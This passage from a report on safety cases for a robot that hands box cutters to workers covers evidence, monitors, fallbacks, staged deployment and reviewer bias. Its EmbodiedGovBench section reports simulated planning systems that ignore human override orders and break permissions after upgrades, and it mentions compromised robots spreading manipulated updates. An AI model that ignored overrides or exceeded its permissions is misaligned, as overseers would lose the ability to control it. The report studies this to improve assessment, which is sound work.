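- The robot runs one named version of the policy.

Five smaller claims support the main one. Each relies on evidence and an assumption, and an assessor can name a finding that would defeat it.

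| Sub-claim | Evidence that exists | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact:** no contact exceeds the limit for the body part | ISO's limits, force measurements, certified speed and force limits | Engineers measured the worst contact on any path the policy can take | A reading above 65 newtons where a seated worker's face could be |
| **Blade:** it is retracted, and the handle faces her | The cutter's mechanism and tests of a blade sensor; little on how VLAs orient tools | The mechanism and the sensor do not fail together | The sensor passes a cutter whose blade has jammed open |
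| **Recipient:** only the trained worker who asked gets the cutter | Tests of a badge reader and of person detection | The badge belongs to the person whose hand is nearest | The robot offers the cutter to a visitor standing beside her |
| **Reaction:** startle, haste or trust does not lead to a cut | Small studies of flinching and startle; trust experiments without tools | Workers react after months as they did in the trials | Recordings show workers reaching for the cutter before the arm stops |
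| **Updates:** a new version is as safe as the old one | Repeated tests; simulated tests of version checks | The old tests still cover what the new version does | The new version offers any tool blade first |

The impact claim is the best supported, because it rests on decades of measurement and does not depend on the policy's goal. The reaction claim is the weakest, because no experiment described so far has had workers take blades from a learning-based robot for months.

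The blade claim shows how several modest tests can replace one impossible one. A clean record of about 3 million handovers would be needed to show the target rate directly. But a cut from a jammed blade requires three things to happen:

$$p_{\text{cut}} = p_{\text{exposed}} \times p_{\text{missed}} \times p_{\text{touched}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

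Here $p_{\text{exposed}}$ is the chance that the robot picks up a cutter with its blade out, $p_{\text{missed}}$ the chance that the sensor then passes it, and $p_{\text{touched}}$ the chance that the worker touches the blade. An assessor can test each separately, using about 3,000 inspected cutters for the first, 300 cutters jammed open for the second, and 30 handovers of a blunt dummy with its edge exposed for the third. If no failures occur, each figure holds with 95% confidence, and all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

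The multiplication is valid only if the second figure describes the cutters that actually jam. Suppose glue from packing tape jams the mechanism and also smears the sensor's window, so the sensor misses the blade in half of these cutters. The rate of cuts is then 50 per million, even though all three tests went well. A tester who jammed clean cutters open with a wedge would not discover this. The assessor therefore has to collect cutters that jammed in real use and run the sensor test on those.

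### What the case requires of a framework

A framework has to require the assessor to examine the object in the gripper as closely as the arm. In interviews for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), one company reported that buyers of arms marketed as "safe" had not expected to need this check, and another was covering tools and workpieces with touch-sensitive skins. On a bladed tool, a skin on the handle could detect that a worker has hold of it, but the blade could still cut them. For a robot that accepts open-ended requests, the assessment has to cover every object it can pick up and include a rule for objects it does not recognise.

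A framework should require tests with varied participants and separate failure rates for each group in the operating conditions, with enough trials per group to give a meaningful estimate. Three failures in 100 handovers is an overall rate of 3%, but if all three happened in the ten handovers to seated workers, the rate for that group is 30%.

An adequate framework would also have to combine different kinds of evidence about the same claim. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to justify how their verification activities work together, and advise using formal proofs only in combination with testing. Webster and colleagues compared three methods on one handover task, which is a good example to follow, provided that the assessor records each prediction before seeing the trial results.

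Monitors need their own validation. Rashid's proved monitor, for example, still needs tests with live sensors. A monitor that decides whether the robot is within its operating conditions can also react too late, raise false alarms, or switch back and forth near the boundary. If a flickering lamp kept moving the brightness across its limit, the robot might repeatedly advance and retreat with the cutter in its gripper. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the robot as outside its operating conditions for a minimum time after each crossing.

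The fallback is hard to design because the safest action changes during the handover. While the robot is approaching, it can stop and keep hold of the cutter. Once the worker has hold of the handle, a sudden release could throw her hand back, and a gripper that stays locked could make her pull. If the gripper has trapped a finger, it has to open. MammoBot has a similar problem because its patients may be unable to hold themselves up. When a session ends, its arms become yielding but stay in place for a few seconds until staff take over.

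A fallback can also cause an injury. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that misread a collision and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Handing control to a person won't always work either, because there may not be enough time. According to Hawkins and colleagues, a driver can need about 35 seconds to steer stably after taking over from an automated car, while a worker with a blade near her palm has less than one second.

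Finally, people outside the manufacturer have to learn what goes wrong. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. An outsider cannot settle such an allegation without access to the robot and its test records. Useful incident reports would include near misses, the policy version, the forces measured and the total number of handovers. The total matters because five near misses in 100 handovers call for a different response than five in 100,000. Accident investigators, independent assessors and workers' safety representatives should be able to see the original data, because a manufacturer's summary may leave out important details.

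### Updates, overrides and recovery

The *EmbodiedGovBench* benchmark is one of the few that test how a robot system copes with changes after deployment. It tested four simplified planning systems in 125 simulated household scenarios, 25 each on forbidden actions, degraded sensors, faults, upgrades and human overrides. One system had an added layer that checked permissions and versions and kept a log. Of the other three, one chose actions by whether they looked feasible, one wrote its own control code, and one simply pursued the task.

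| | Added checking layer | Feasibility-based | Code-writing | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades detected | 100% | 68% | 40% | 40% |
| Permission violations after upgrades | 0% | 28% | 47% | 50% |
| Human overrides obeyed | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Recoveries kept within proper limits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks completed, all scenarios | 69.6% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 89.6% |

A comparison of completed tasks would have favoured the three systems that ignored most or all override orders. The checking layer's success is less surprising, because the researchers built it to do what the benchmark measures. But it detected upgrades more reliably than it adapted its plan to them, scoring only 0.32 out of 1 for adaptation.

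The upgrades consisted of new version numbers, changed permissions and withdrawn functions. Retraining a VLA is different because the robot may keep the same permissions but start offering cutters blade first. A version check can therefore trigger a new assessment but not replace it. In AMLAS, the developer repeats the deployment stage whenever a component changes. For the box-cutter robot, a sensible minimum would be to look again for every defeating finding in the safety case, starting with the orientation of each tool. Kolhar adds that if robots in a fleet share what they learn, the developer also has to check incoming updates, since one compromised robot could pass on manipulated ones.

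The recovery result is uninformative. All four systems scored 100% because trying again almost never broke a rule in these scenarios, and the researchers say harder faults are needed. In a handover, trying again could be the wrong response, because a robot that failed to sense the worker's hand might push the cutter forward a second time. No one has shown, either, that a high score on this benchmark predicts fewer incidents in real use.

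### Evidence first, or deployment in stages?

Kolhar, a test engineer at Figure AI writing in a personal capacity, wants developers to define adequate test coverage before they deploy a robot, "not after the first incident". The opposing view is that some evidence can be gathered only in the field, so developers should deploy in small stages and learn from the robots in use.

There are good reasons for staged deployment beyond the wish to sell robots sooner. No laboratory trial shows the habits people form over six months of working with a robot, and no team can list every situation that might arise in an open workplace. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, whose developers had used AMLAS, revealed hazardous conditions that the design stage had missed. Fleets also collect data quickly. Ten robots that each perform 40 handovers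 per shift would reach 30,000 handovers in 75 shifts.

But a simple calculation shows what it would cost to prove safety this way. To show with 95% confidence that injuries occur in fewer than a fraction $p$ of handovers, a developer needs about $3/p$ handovers without an injury. If the true rate is exactly $p$, the expected number of injuries in that time is

$$p \times \frac{3}{p} = 3$$

The answer is the same whether the injuries are bruises or severed tendons, and whether there are ten robots or ten thousand. A larger fleet only makes the three injuries happen sooner. The workers who bear this risk also do not decide whether to take it.

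The two positions conflict less if the hazard is separated from people's behaviour around the robot. A developer can learn in the field how people reach, startle and lose caution while the robot carries a blunt cutter that marks gloves with ink. Evidence about impact, exposed blades and the fallback has to come first, because a failure in any of these injures someone directly. European law requires a declaration of conformity before sale in any case. The developer would fit real blades only if the rate of ink marks stayed below a limit set in advance, and would return the robot to the previous stage if a worker reached in early. This plan still depends on people treating a blunt cutter much like a sharp one, so the first weeks with real blades need close observation.

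### Can a safety case mislead the people who write it?

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. The standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

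Defenders of safety cases reply that people writing one should list defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong, and then try to confirm them. Suppose a developer cites 30,000 recorded handovers as evidence that a robot never offers a cutter blade first. A defeater can contradict the claim, for example if one of the recordings shows a blade-first handover. It can discredit the evidence, for example if the blade was out of the camera's view in a third of the runs. Or it can show that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, for example because all 30,000 handovers took place at one bench. The last kind is the easiest to overlook because the recordings and the count are both correct.

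Independent reviewers have less reason than developers to protect the safety argument. In SACE, developers may have an independent expert review the hazards to validate them, but they may choose further analysis instead. AMLAS is stricter about test data, which must be collected and managed independently of the network's developers. Neither arrangement helps much if the reviewer sees only the finished documents, which would not mention the glue on the sensor's window.

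Some indirect evidence suggests that looking for contradictions works. Webster and colleagues discovered missing grip failures by comparing methods that disagreed, and the prostate tool's developers revised their hazard analysis after problems appeared in use. These cases show that deliberate comparison can expose errors, but they don't show that written defeaters reduce accidents. Paterson and colleagues' ongoing evaluation of AMLAS is also meant to provide qualitative insights, mainly into whether the method is practical and produces a clear safety case.

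Researchers could run a more direct test fairly cheaply by planting known errors in several copies of a safety case. They could give some reviewers the usual instructions, ask others to list and pursue defeaters, and count the errors each group finds. Until someone does this for robots that work within reach of people, the argument for defeaters and independent review rests mostly on its plausibility and on the poor record of safety cases that nobody challenged.
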